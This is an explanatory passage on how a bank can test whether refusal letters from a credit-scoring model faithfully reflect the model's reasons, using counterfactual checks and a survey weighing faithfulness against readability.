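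The bank therefore has to check the letter against the model separately. To test the advice, it can take 1,000 past refusals, change each applicant's debts to the figure in the letter and count how often the model approves. To test the stated reason, it can replace the postcode with an average one, do the same with the debts, and see which change raises the score more. This comparison can mislead when features are closely linked, but it should expose a letter that leaves out an important cause. Both checks cost very little compared with recruiting 400 people, so the bank should do them first.

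In Liao and colleagues' survey, faithfulness was the highest-rated criterion overall, at 4.31, ahead of ease of understanding at 3.96. The two can conflict: one specialist was willing to leave out some details to help newcomers, and Liao and colleagues suggest that lay people may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. The bank could face this choice with the applicant who owed €12,000. A new job had lost that applicant 6 points. A letter that mentions only the debts would be easier to follow and would probably score better, but it would leave out a real reason for the refusal. Each time the bank simplifies the letter, it should check the new version against the model again, even if more readers pass.
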